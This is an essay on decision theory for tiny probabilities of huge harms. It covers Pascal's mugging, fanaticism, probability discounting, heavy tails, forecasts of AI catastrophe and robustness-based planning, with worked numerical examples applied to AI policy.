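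In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a version with a reward instead of a threat. Russell (2022) retells and continues it in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. If Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the stranger will deliver, the offer is worth 1,000 happy days on average. The philosopher Petra Kosonen points out in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* that if Pascal thinks the chance is lower, the stranger can promise more.

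Fanaticism is the view that Pascal should accept if the offer is large enough. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it more exactly as the view that, for any probability above zero and any guaranteed benefit, some finite prize is large enough that the chance of winning it is better than the guarantee. The same idea applies to harms. Expected value leads to fanaticism whenever there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be.

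### The case for accepting fanaticism

Most people find fanaticism absurd, but the alternatives have strange consequences too. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes someone on their deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working, which seems like a good trade. The next ticket gives 100 years with a 99.8% chance, which seems better still. After 50,000 such trades, the ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10²¹, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

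Each trade looked like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory for comparing gambles has to accept one of three unattractive positions:

- Recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism, means preferring the last ticket to the first.
- Timidity means refusing one of the trades, because at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny fall in its probability.
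- Non-transitivity means accepting that each ticket is better than the one before but denying that the last is better than the first.

A similar series works for harms, starting with the example's 2% chance of −1,000. A harm ten times as severe, with a probability only 1% lower in relative terms (1.98%), seems worse. Repeating this step 986 times brings the probability below one in a million. Anyone who agrees that every step made things worse, and who accepts transitivity, must conclude that the final gamble is worse than the original one. But by then the severity has 989 zeros, so the argument shows only that some harm is bad enough to outweigh the original gamble at one in a million. Showing that −1 billion is bad enough requires a rule, such as expected value, that specifies how much extra severity makes up for a lower probability.

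Wilkinson accepts fanaticism but illustrates a counterintuitive implication. A donor could spend $2,000 on bed nets that are certain to prevent one death from malaria, or on research into an exotic form of computing that might one day support infinitely many blissful lives. A fanatic has to choose the research even if its chance of success has a hundred zeros after the decimal point.

One of Wilkinson's arguments starts from the principle that multiplying the stakes of two options by the same amount shouldn't change which is better. If saving one life for certain is better than a 90% chance of saving two, then saving a million for certain should be better than a 90% chance of saving two million, because a life is worth the same however many others are at stake. Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either give up this principle or let tiny differences in probability have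 absurdly large effects.

Wilkinson also doubts that our intuitions about tiny probabilities are very reliable. For example, jurors are about as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance.

The philosopher Bradley Monton (2019) objected that maximising expected value works well over a long series of gambles, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a one-in-a-quadrillion bet. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, so some of these bets will succeed if enough people make them. This is a good reply for separate gambles, such as research into many different diseases, but it is much weaker for human extinction, because everyone shares the same outcome and good luck elsewhere can't offset it.

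Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* stresses another problem with fanaticism. Nobody can be completely sure that infinite value is impossible, so by their own view, fanatics should spend their lives pursuing tiny chances of it and ignore every finite good. Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* takes a middle position, according to a summary of the paper. Tarsney thinks it may be rational to have no settled preference between a safe option and an extreme long shot, in which case neither choice is a mistake.

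### Ways out, tried on the example

There are several ways to stop one extreme scenario from dominating. The table applies them to the example, with and without the one-in-a-million scenario.

| Rule | Five scenarios | With the extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | −17.4 | −1,017.4 |
| Ignore scenarios below 1 in 10,000 | −17.4 | −17.4 |
| Same rule, after splitting catastrophe into 300 monthly scenarios | +2.7 | +2.7 |
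| Ignore scenarios below 1 in 2 quadrillion | −17.4 | −1,017.4 |
| Ignore the worst and best 1 in 10,000 of outcomes | −17.3 | −17.3 |
| Treat no outcome as worse than −10,000 | −17.4 | −17.4 |
| Give worse outcomes extra weight | −40.7 | −2,040.7 |

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Monton recommends treating very small probabilities as zero, but the threshold is hard to choose. Kosonen reports that the 18th-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Monton's own threshold is 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks reasonable people can choose different ones. The extreme scenario counts for nothing under the two older thresholds but keeps its full weight under Monton's.

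The results also depend on how an author divides the future into scenarios. Suppose the 2% catastrophe is equally likely in any month of the next 25 years. Each month then has a 1 in 15,000 chance, which is below Buffon's threshold. Someone who lists the months as separate scenarios will ignore all 300 and conclude that the outlook is good. Kosonen makes the same point with hours and calls it mad to ignore a high total risk for this reason.

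Merging scenarios has the opposite effect. If the author combines catastrophe and the extreme scenario into one called "disaster", the merged scenario has a probability of just over 2% and an average severity of about −51,000, so no sensible threshold would remove it.

*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) lists further problems with ignoring unlikely possibilities. People who ignore the extreme scenario won't care whether its severity is −1 billion or −1 trillion, and they won't give up anything to make it less likely. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. Each possible payout is too unlikely to count, yet the game is obviously worth playing.

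Defenders of the rule can group similar outcomes before applying the threshold, as *Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes. This would put the 300 months back together, but someone still has to decide what counts as similar.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, tail discounting, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. If each slice is 1 in 10,000, the extreme scenario is ignored but almost all of the 2% catastrophe still counts, however finely someone divides it by date. However, Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, shows that people who discount small probabilities can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of tail discounting leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to preferences that form a cycle.

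### Limiting how bad an outcome can be

A second approach is to put a limit on utility. If no outcome can be worse than −10,000, the extreme scenario contributes only −0.01. The limit would have to be as low as −20 million for the extreme scenario to matter as much as the catastrophe.

A cap on benefits is often plausible when the benefit is money, and utility in Jones's model is capped when its curvature is above 1. A cap on the badness of deaths or suffering is much harder to defend. Beckstead and Thomas point out that another year of a miserable life doesn't seem less bad because many such years came before it. If badness were capped for the whole world, a billion extra deaths would hardly matter once things were bad enough.

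Caps also make distant events strangely important. If the total value of the universe has an upper limit, wonderful civilisations that flourished long ago in remote galaxies may already have brought the total close to that limit. Lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty today would then do almost no good. Wilkinson raises the same kind of problem with events in ancient Egypt. One could cap only the value that our own choices add, but then the result depends on which choices someone evaluates together.

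### Giving the worst case more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak (2013) developed risk-weighted expected utility for people who reasonably care more about avoiding bad outcomes than expected value allows. The calculation starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well. For the five scenarios it gives

risk-weighted value = −1,000 + r(98%) × 980 + r(92%) × 15 + r(80%) × 7 + r(35%) × 8

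If r leaves probabilities unchanged, the result is the ordinary expected value, −17.4. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which makes each improvement count for less. The catastrophe's weight then almost doubles, from 2% to 3.96%, which lowers the result to −40.7. The extreme scenario's weight also doubles, so it contributes −2,000 instead of −1,000.

Caution therefore makes the problem worse when the extreme scenario is a harm, and it doesn't remove the problem when the scenario is a benefit. Beckstead and Thomas show that the theory remains reckless unless utility has an upper limit, because a large enough benefit can make up for any reduction in weight.

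Pettigrew's *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* shows that giving extra weight to the worst case can favour hastening extinction over preventing it, since a long future might contain enormous suffering. Pettigrew leaves open whether to accept this conclusion or reject the assumptions behind it. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies that cautious people could instead work directly on making the future less dangerous. That seems right in practice, since hastening extinction also destroys every chance of a good future.

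It also matters what someone is cautious about. Someone who fears a terrible world will put more effort into preventing unlikely catastrophes, while someone who fears achieving nothing will put in less, because that work usually makes no difference. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* models the fear of achieving nothing separately. That fear is understandable in someone choosing a career, but it concerns their own record more than the people at risk.

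### Averages that depend on the tail

So far we have assumed that the probabilities and severities are known, but with heavy tails, the average loss can be almost impossible to estimate. Suppose the smallest possible loss is 1 and the chance of a loss greater than x is 1/xᵃ, so that a smaller a means a heavier tail. The average loss is a / (a − 1) if a is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

| a | Chance of a loss above 100 | Average loss |
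|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% | 2 |
| 1.1 | 0.63% | 11 |
| 1.01 | 0.95% | 101 |
| 1 | 1% | Infinite |

An analyst would need tens of thousands of recorded losses to tell the last two rows apart reliably, even though one average is 101 and the other is infinite. A short record also usually understates the average. When a is 1.1, the worst 1% of losses account for about two thirds of the average, but a list of 50 losses probably includes none that large.

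The economist Martin Weitzman applied this reasoning to climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Scientists have limited data on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and Weitzman showed that this uncertainty gives the predicted damage a heavy tail. Under a standard utility function, in which welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, that tail makes the expected benefit of protecting future consumption infinite. Society should apparently be willing to sacrifice almost anything to reduce the risk. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

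William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only in the special case where the tail is heavy enough and welfare falls fast enough as consumption nears zero. Taken literally, such a utility function implies that people would pay unlimited amounts to avoid the slightest chance of having nothing, which they plainly don't. Robert Pindyck added in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that if the welfare society can lose is limited, a heavy tail doesn't necessarily justify more spending than a thin one.

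The critics are right that the infinity comes from how the formula behaves near zero consumption, where there is no evidence to support it. Weitzman knew that a floor would make the answer finite. But that answer depends heavily on where the economist puts the floor, and climate data can't help with that choice. The answer in the AI example depends in the same way on the choice of −1 billion.

### Why huge estimates tend to be too high

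Errors in estimates also matter, even if the estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, because choosing the highest estimate tends to select one that is too high. Smith and Winkler described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose three projects are all worth zero, and an analyst's estimates of them are unbiased but have a typical error of one point. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85 points. Someone who searches a long list of AI scenarios for the one with the greatest expected harm should likewise assume that its estimate is probably too high.

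Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011) that people should combine such estimates with a prior, which is what they would have expected before seeing the estimate. If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves, the adjusted estimate is

adjusted estimate = prior average + V / (V + E) × (estimate − prior average)

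where V is the variance of true values across projects and E is the variance of the estimate's error. Suppose projects are typically worth 10 points, with a standard deviation of 10. A careful study says that project A is worth 30 points, with a standard error of 5. A rough calculation says that project B is worth 1,000 points, with a standard error of 500.

- Project A: V / (V + E) = 100 / 125 = 0.8, so the adjusted estimate is 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 26.
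- Project B: V / (V + E) = 100 / 250,100 = 0.0004, so the adjusted estimate is 10 + 0.0004 × 990 = 10.4.

Project B looked 33 times better than project A but turned out to be worth less than half as much, because its estimate was so uncertain that it provided almost no information.

This result depends heavily on the bell-shaped prior, under which a project worth 1,000 points is practically impossible. Suppose instead that projects typically differ from a median of 10 points by a factor of about three. If the estimate for A is usually within about 25% of the truth and the estimate for B is usually within a factor of ten, the adjusted averages are about 30 for A and 43 for B. Shrinkage still removes more than 95% of B's apparent value, but B is now the better project. People who use a prior can therefore still allow for huge stakes, but they have to state how often they think such stakes are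 real.

Shrinkage also explains why some tiny probabilities deserve more trust than others. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a large asteroid impact from long records of objects and craters. The mugger's chance of having magic powers is a made-up number that could be wrong by a factor of a trillion. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* similarly distinguishes low chances that are features of the world, as in a lottery, from low probabilities that reflect our own uncertainty. Someone can ignore low probabilities that reflect uncertainty and still take odds like a lottery's into account.

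### Is AI catastrophe a Pascalian risk?

The surveyed probabilities of AI catastrophe are far too high to dismiss concern about it as Pascal's mugging, though people sometimes do. The medians in the surveys of AI researchers and in the LEAP panel's forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1% to 10%. Kosonen cites Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century. All of these are at least 100 times Buffon's 1 in 10,000, the highest of the three thresholds. An entry on *Pascal's mugging* in an effective altruism reference guide notes that people sometimes misapply the term to cases with high stakes, whatever the probability.

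Societies also take much smaller risks seriously. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* (2022) points out that jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and that fewer than one in a million flights end in a fatal crash because of an engine failure. Pilots still train for engine failures, and nobody calls this a case of Pascal's mugging. The essay puts the chance of a planet-killing asteroid between one in a million and one in ten million per century, yet most people are glad that somebody is watching for one.

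But the chance that one person will prevent an AI catastrophe may be tiny even if the catastrophe is likely. Suppose 10,000 people could together reduce its probability from 2% to 1%. The average person's share of the reduction is then one in a million. In almost every possible future, that person's actions don't affect whether the catastrophe happens. Kosonen considers this the strongest argument for ignoring such risks because of small probabilities.

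Kosonen replies with the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. Many defence systems could fire at it, each with only a tiny chance of success, but if enough of them fired, they would almost certainly stop it. If every operator ignores tiny probabilities, nobody fires and the asteroid hits. Voters face the same problem, because one vote in an election with more than ten million voters often has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being decisive. A rule is bad for decisions like these if it leads each person to do nothing when everyone would be much better off if they all acted.

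The comparison with voting is limited because political scientists can use past results to estimate the chance that one vote decides an election, and AI safety research has no such record. One reader of the essay on small probabilities estimated the value of a year's work by multiplying five numbers, each uncertain by a factor of ten. Another pointed out that the work might do harm, for example by speeding up AI development. If a project has a 60% chance of reducing the risk and a 40% chance of increasing it by the same amount, its expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if it were certain to reduce the risk.

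Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* shows how easily this reasoning can be taken too far. A mugger in a pub asks Pascal for a pint, appealing only to plausible facts about the long-term future and the minuscule chance that an everyday action will affect it. If trillions of future lives are at stake, almost any action can appear to have enormous expected value.

A useful check on a project to prevent a catastrophe is to count only the people alive today. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion of them, one person whose work lowers its probability by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. Even if that estimate is a thousand times too high, the work saves eight. A project that looks worthwhile only when quadrillions of possible future lives are counted is much more like Pascal's mugging than one that passes this test. People judging the overall outlook can give a 2% chance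 of catastrophe its full weight without settling what any individual can do about it.

### How insurers describe AI losses

Insurers must weigh extreme scenarios carefully, because misjudging the worst cases can bankrupt them. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), insurance specialists and AI researchers see signs that extreme losses from AI are becoming more likely. A typical incident in 2022 was a chatbot that invented a refund policy, but by 2025 and 2026 AI companies faced lawsuits over deaths. AI agents are also improving so quickly that past claims soon become a poor guide to future ones.

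Losses may also happen together. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so one defect could affect thousands of customers. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million this year. The expected loss is $10 million whether or not the clients' losses are connected. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay about $19 million on average in the worst 1% of years. If the clients all use the same model and their losses always occur together, it will pay $1 billion in those years.

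Damage can also spread through the economy. Trout and colleagues warn that a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of output if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the collapse of terrorism insurance halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. For the most extreme AI risks, such as loss of control, Trout and colleagues propose special arrangements that could include a shared fund for AI developers, catastrophe bonds and government support.

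The averages of $19 million and $1 billion in the worst 1% of years are examples of expected shortfall, which is the average outcome in the worst few per cent of cases. It reveals a difference that the mean hides. In the original five-scenario example, the worst 5% of cases consist of the 2% catastrophe and half of the 6% chance of serious cyber harm:

expected shortfall at 5% = (2% × −1,000 + 3% × −20) / 5% = −412

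A world certain to have a welfare of −17.4 would have the same expected value as the example, but its expected shortfall would be only −17.4. Readers who see both numbers can tell that the example's average is bad because of a few terrible outcomes, not because things are likely to go slightly wrong.

Banks have long used another measure, value at risk, which gives the outcome at the edge of the worst 5%. In the example this is −20. If the catastrophe were ten times as severe, value at risk would still be −20, while expected shortfall would fall to −4,012. For this reason the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced value at risk with expected shortfall in its main rules on trading losses.

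Expected shortfall is just as sensitive to the one-in-a-million scenario as the mean is. Including that scenario changes expected shortfall from −412 to about −20,400. An author can publish the figures with and without the scenario to show readers how much depends on it. If the tail is so heavy that the mean loss is infinite, expected shortfall is infinite too. Insurers avoid this by capping what a policy pays, so victims or the government bear any losses above the cap.

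## What can be done without credible probabilities?

Expected values, break-even points and expected shortfall are useful only if someone can say, at least roughly, how likely a catastrophe is. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can do this for AI. They don't mind academics or companies making such forecasts, but they object to governments using them to justify burdensome restrictions, such as a ban on releasing powerful models for anyone to download. They think a government that limits people's freedom owes those people reasons they can examine.

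### The case against probabilities of AI catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic, and they think all three fail here.

The usual way to estimate a probability is to look at past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form a reference class. Forecasters have proposed several reference classes for human extinction caused by AI, including animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. We can learn little from any of these about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

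A well-tested theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and physics lets them extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact must be to raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. But the danger from AI depends on technical progress and politics, which follow no comparable laws.

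That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 still ranged from 0.25% to 12%, with a median of 3%. The median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use track records to decide whose forecasts of rare events to trust. They imagine a forecaster, F, who knows the true probability of everything, and another, G, who gives the same probabilities as F but never goes below 1%. G can exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold with barely any effect on G's average score. If true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, G's average squared error is higher than F's by only 0.01³ / 3, or about one three-millionth. If F and G forecast different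 events, we would need something like a trillion forecasts to be confident of seeing the difference.

This overstates the difficulty, because nobody has to rely on the overall average. If 300 independent events each have a 1% chance, at least one will happen about 95% of the time. Someone who looked only at G's 1% forecasts and found that none of the first 300 had come true would have good reason to think they were too high. But the strongest part of the argument is that human extinction has no reference class, so there are no 300 similar events to check.

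Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are inflated. People who worry about AI are more likely to join the field of AI safety or take up forecasting, and one common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens. They set aside possible reasons for underestimates because they think people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. Much of their conclusion depends on this premise. Someone who thinks companies should have to show their products are safe would put the burden on people who oppose restrictions.

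### What a decision implies about probability

Defenders of forecasting reply that a policy has to weigh the scenarios somehow, and that doing it without numbers only hides the weights. Suppose a restriction costs 1 point and would prevent a loss of 1,000 points in a catastrophe. An official who rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the catastrophe had less than a 1-in-1,000 chance. The official may never have thought of a number, but the bet is the same, and it is harder for anyone else to criticize. (Officials can also reject a restriction because it violates someone's rights, which implies nothing about probability.)

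Words are a poor substitute for numerical probabilities. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence that people can't interpret such numbers, but they needed a number themselves to explain how far they disagreed with her. They write that 15% is about a thousand times what they would call techno-optimism, which implies a figure near 0.015%.

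One reader of the essay pointed out that unreliable estimates also weaken the essay's own argument. Narayanan and Kapoor assert that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they know. The essay recommends policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader wanted those policies to do some good if the risk is high, too.

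Another reader shared Sarma and colleagues' objection that a bare probability doesn't show what a policy would change, and added a difficulty specific to AI. For asteroids, the natural baseline is what would happen if nobody did anything. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A bare probability of doom doesn't show how much of this work the forecaster assumed. Asking for two conditional forecasts, one with the policy and one without, would at least make that assumption explicit.

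### How AI forecasts have turned out

Forecasts of AI progress have a mixed record. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. The research organisation Convergence Analysis cites a 2019 Metaculus contest in which the site's AI forecasts only narrowly beat chance.

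Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate, at least on tests of AI ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 421 people's predictions with what happened. Most of the forecasters were fairly new to the field and expected rapid progress.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
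| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did well when they could extend a trend and worse on AI's effects in the world. They also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasters' average squared error on these questions was 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to judge their skill.

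People who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later, so a year of results didn't show which group to trust about the following decades. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of milestones like these because forecasters can build a track record on them. The 2025 results give some support to treating such forecasts differently from others. They also suggest that the track record will be more informative about test scores than about harm.

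### The scenario planners' dispute

Business planners have argued since the 1970s about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) traces scenario planning to Herman Kahn, who wrote stories of possible nuclear wars at RAND in the 1950s and didn't mean them as predictions. When General Electric and Shell later adapted the idea, Ian Wilson's team at General Electric gave its four scenarios rough probabilities, but Pierre Wack's team at Shell refused to. Wack thought managers were already too fond of numerical forecasts and would treat a scenario with a percentage attached as another forecast. Shell's scenarios became famous, Wilson stopped using probabilities, and most consultants followed Wack.

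Planners in this tradition argue that the least likely scenario sometimes deserves the most attention. They also find that a team can usually agree on which scenarios are plausible but rarely on how likely they are. Some tell managers to treat all the scenarios as equally likely so that they plan for each one. That advice still assigns each scenario a probability, which depends on how many scenarios the planners wrote.

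Millett had run more than 100 scenario projects, mostly with software that calculates probabilities, and noticed that managers come to prefer scenarios that suit the company's culture or hopes, even when told to treat them all equally. A probability makes it harder to dismiss a likely scenario that nobody likes, and having to defend the number exposes hidden assumptions. Millett concludes that scenarios should be given probabilities under certain conditions, including enough time and money, and managers who are comfortable with numbers. These conditions all concern the company, so they don't help with an event so unusual that nobody can estimate its probability well.

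In *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, Goodwin and Wright reviewed statistical models, expert judgement, prediction markets and several other methods, and concluded that none can be relied on for the probabilities of rare events with large effects. Experts learn to give good probabilities when they get quick feedback, as weather forecasters do every day. But a life insurance underwriter may wait 20 years to discover that a client was a bad risk, and in one study underwriters did little better than laypeople.

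Scenario planning can also miss a coming crisis. Goodwin and Wright describe an exercise for the mortgage business of a large European bank, held months before the American subprime crisis. The directors showed no awareness of anything that might lead to such a crisis, and the bank was thinking of increasing its subprime lending.

*Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, a companion paper by Wright and Goodwin, suggests working backwards from bad results to their causes. Planners take one of their objectives, such as profit, and write down the worst result they can imagine. They then make it worse, ask what could cause it, and repeat this until nobody can think of a plausible cause. The paper also recommends options that are flexible, diversified and insurable, because these offer some protection against events no one thought to list. Such protection costs money,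 though, and an organisation can't prepare for everything. Wright and Goodwin found no systematic method in the crisis-management literature for deciding which crises to prepare for first.

### Choosing from a table without probabilities

Decision theorists have proposed rules that need only a table of results. In this invented table, a government can proceed with AI development or restrict it. Results are measured in the same welfare points as before. Restriction makes a catastrophe less harmful, perhaps because fewer essential services depend on AI.

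| | Mild progress | Boom | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | +5 | +20 | −1,000 |
| Restrict | +2 | +8 | −300 |
| Regret after proceeding | 0 | 0 | 700 |
| Regret after restricting | 3 | 12 | 0 |

Counting favours proceeding, which does better in two scenarios out of three.

The maximin rule compares the worst result of each option and picks the better one. It favours restricting, because −300 is better than −1,000.

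An option's regret in a scenario is how much worse it does than the best option for that scenario. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here it again picks restricting, whose largest regret is 12, compared with 700 for the alternative.

Regret has the advantage of counting both the harm from ignoring a real danger and the harm from acting on a false one. In *Europe 2031 is a bet, not a forecast*, Frederike criticizes a popular scenario for counting only the first. The scenario describes in detail how Europe fails to secure its own position in AI and becomes poor and powerless by 2031. It leaves out the harm from acting if the danger turns out not to be real, which could include billions in wasted spending and deeper dependence on American cloud companies.

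For comparison, suppose that the catastrophe has a probability of q, and that mild progress and a boom are equally likely otherwise. Restricting costs an average of 7.5 points in the two good scenarios and saves 700 points in the bad one, so it has the higher expected value if

700q > 7.5 × (1 − q)

This is true when q is above about 1.1%. Maximin and minimax regret recommend restriction at any probability, including one in a trillion.

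Both rules have other odd results. Suppose restriction improved the catastrophe only from −1,000 to −999. Restriction would still be the maximin choice, even though it would give up 12 points in a boom to gain one point in a catastrophe. It would have the higher expected value only if the probability of catastrophe were above 88%.

Under minimax regret, adding an option can change the ranking of the others, even if the new option is not chosen. If a third option, "accelerate", is added that yields +5 with mild progress, +1,000 in a boom and −2,000 in a catastrophe, the largest regrets become 980 for proceeding, 992 for restricting and 1,700 for accelerating. Accelerating ranks last, but adding it moves proceeding ahead of restricting.

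Adding a scenario can do the same. With the original two options, we could add a scenario in which a hostile country overtakes one that restricts AI, with a result of −2,000 after restricting and −100 after proceeding. Maximin and minimax regret would then both switch to proceeding. Both rules ignore how likely the scenario is, so a far-fetched scenario counts as much as a likely one, and the dispute over probabilities becomes a dispute over which scenarios to include in the table.

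### When restriction doesn't help

The table assumes that restriction makes a catastrophe much less harmful. If restriction doesn't reduce the harm, both options yield −1,000 in a catastrophe, and proceeding is better in the other two scenarios. Proceeding is then the right choice unless a catastrophe is certain, however severe it would be.

| Harm that restriction prevents in a catastrophe | Restrict if the probability is above |
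|---|---|
| 700 points | 1.1% |
| 100 points | 7% |
| 10 points | 43% |
| None | Never |

Two people can therefore agree that AI is very dangerous and still disagree about restricting it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restriction would increase the danger, the case for it fails even if the most pessimistic forecast is correct. Their doubts about the probability then matter much less than their claim about the effects of restriction, which people can examine separately for each policy.

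### Testing a plan against many futures

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making, a more practical approach that RAND researchers developed. Analysts usually predict the future and then look for the best plan. In robust decision making, they start with a plan, run it through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions, and find out what the futures where it fails have in common. They then change the plan and test it again. The aim is a plan that does acceptably well in a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

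In 2007, RAND researchers tested a Southern California water agency's long-term plan, which did not account for climate change. They ran the plan through 200 cases and counted it as a failure when its total cost, including the cost of water shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. It failed in about 120 cases. Six factors were uncertain, but costs were high only when three changes occurred together: rainfall fell by at least 10%, less of the rain reached groundwater, and climate change disrupted imported water more than expected.

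The researchers then tried a version of the plan in which the agency would compare supply and demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. This alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan with some extra recycling and storage, which failed in 25. Customers who doubted climate change also supported it, because they weren't asked to agree on a forecast.

Counting the cases in which each version of the plan works is a legitimate way to compare them, because both were tested on the same 200 cases. If one version works in every case where the other does, and in some others too, it is at least as reliable whatever weights anyone gives the cases. But the share of cases in which a plan fails is not its probability of failure. If the researchers had added 200 wetter cases that the original plan could handle, its failure rate would have dropped from 60% to 30%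 without any change in the climate.

The results also depend on what counts as acceptable. If any result above −500 in the table of AI policies is acceptable, restricting passes in all three scenarios and proceeding passes in two. If the standard is a gain of at least 5 points, proceeding passes in two and restricting in only one. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, examine this rule, which they call robust satisficing, as a principle of decision theory. Its users avoid one kind of weighting, but they have to decide where to set the standard, and cautious and bold people will set it differently.

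Robust decision making can also show which disagreements matter. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether renewing the government's terrorism insurance programme would cost taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues report that RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack with losses above $40 billion, and how much Congress would pay to uninsured victims. Two government agencies had assumed that Congress would pay these victims nothing and concluded that the programme would be expensive, but on almost any other assumption it saved money.

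RAND plotted this result with the probability of a large attack on one axis and the share of losses that Congress would cover on the other. Readers could find their own view on the plot and see which side of the break-even line it fell on. The analysis still uses probability, but only at this last step, and readers don't have to agree on a number first.

### Stress tests

A stress test checks whether an institution would survive a particular shock. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital and must keep at least $5 billion. If a 50% fall in the price of AI companies' shares would cost it $6 billion, the bank fails the test, and its managers can see this without knowing how likely the fall is. They can also run the test in reverse to find the smallest fall that would take the bank below its minimum, which is about 42% if losses grow in proportion to the fall. They then have to decide whether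 a fall of that size is worth guarding against, which is easier to discuss than the chance of "an AI crash".

Probability still affects the choice of shock. A regulator who tests banks against a 50% fall in share prices but not a 95% fall has judged that only the first is worth the cost of extra capital. Regulators also need to choose different kinds of shock, because a bank that passes ten tests of falling share prices may still be unprepared for a cyberattack.

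The Bank of England has begun to use AI scenarios in this way, according to The Insider's *Банк Англии смоделировал обвал рынков из-за скоординированного поведения ИИ-агентов*. It is running simulations to explore when AI agents that trade on financial markets might all act alike and make a crisis worse. It is also studying how a sharp fall in the prices of AI-related assets would affect the British economy, and including AI scenarios in its tests of whether financial firms can withstand cyberattacks and other disruption.

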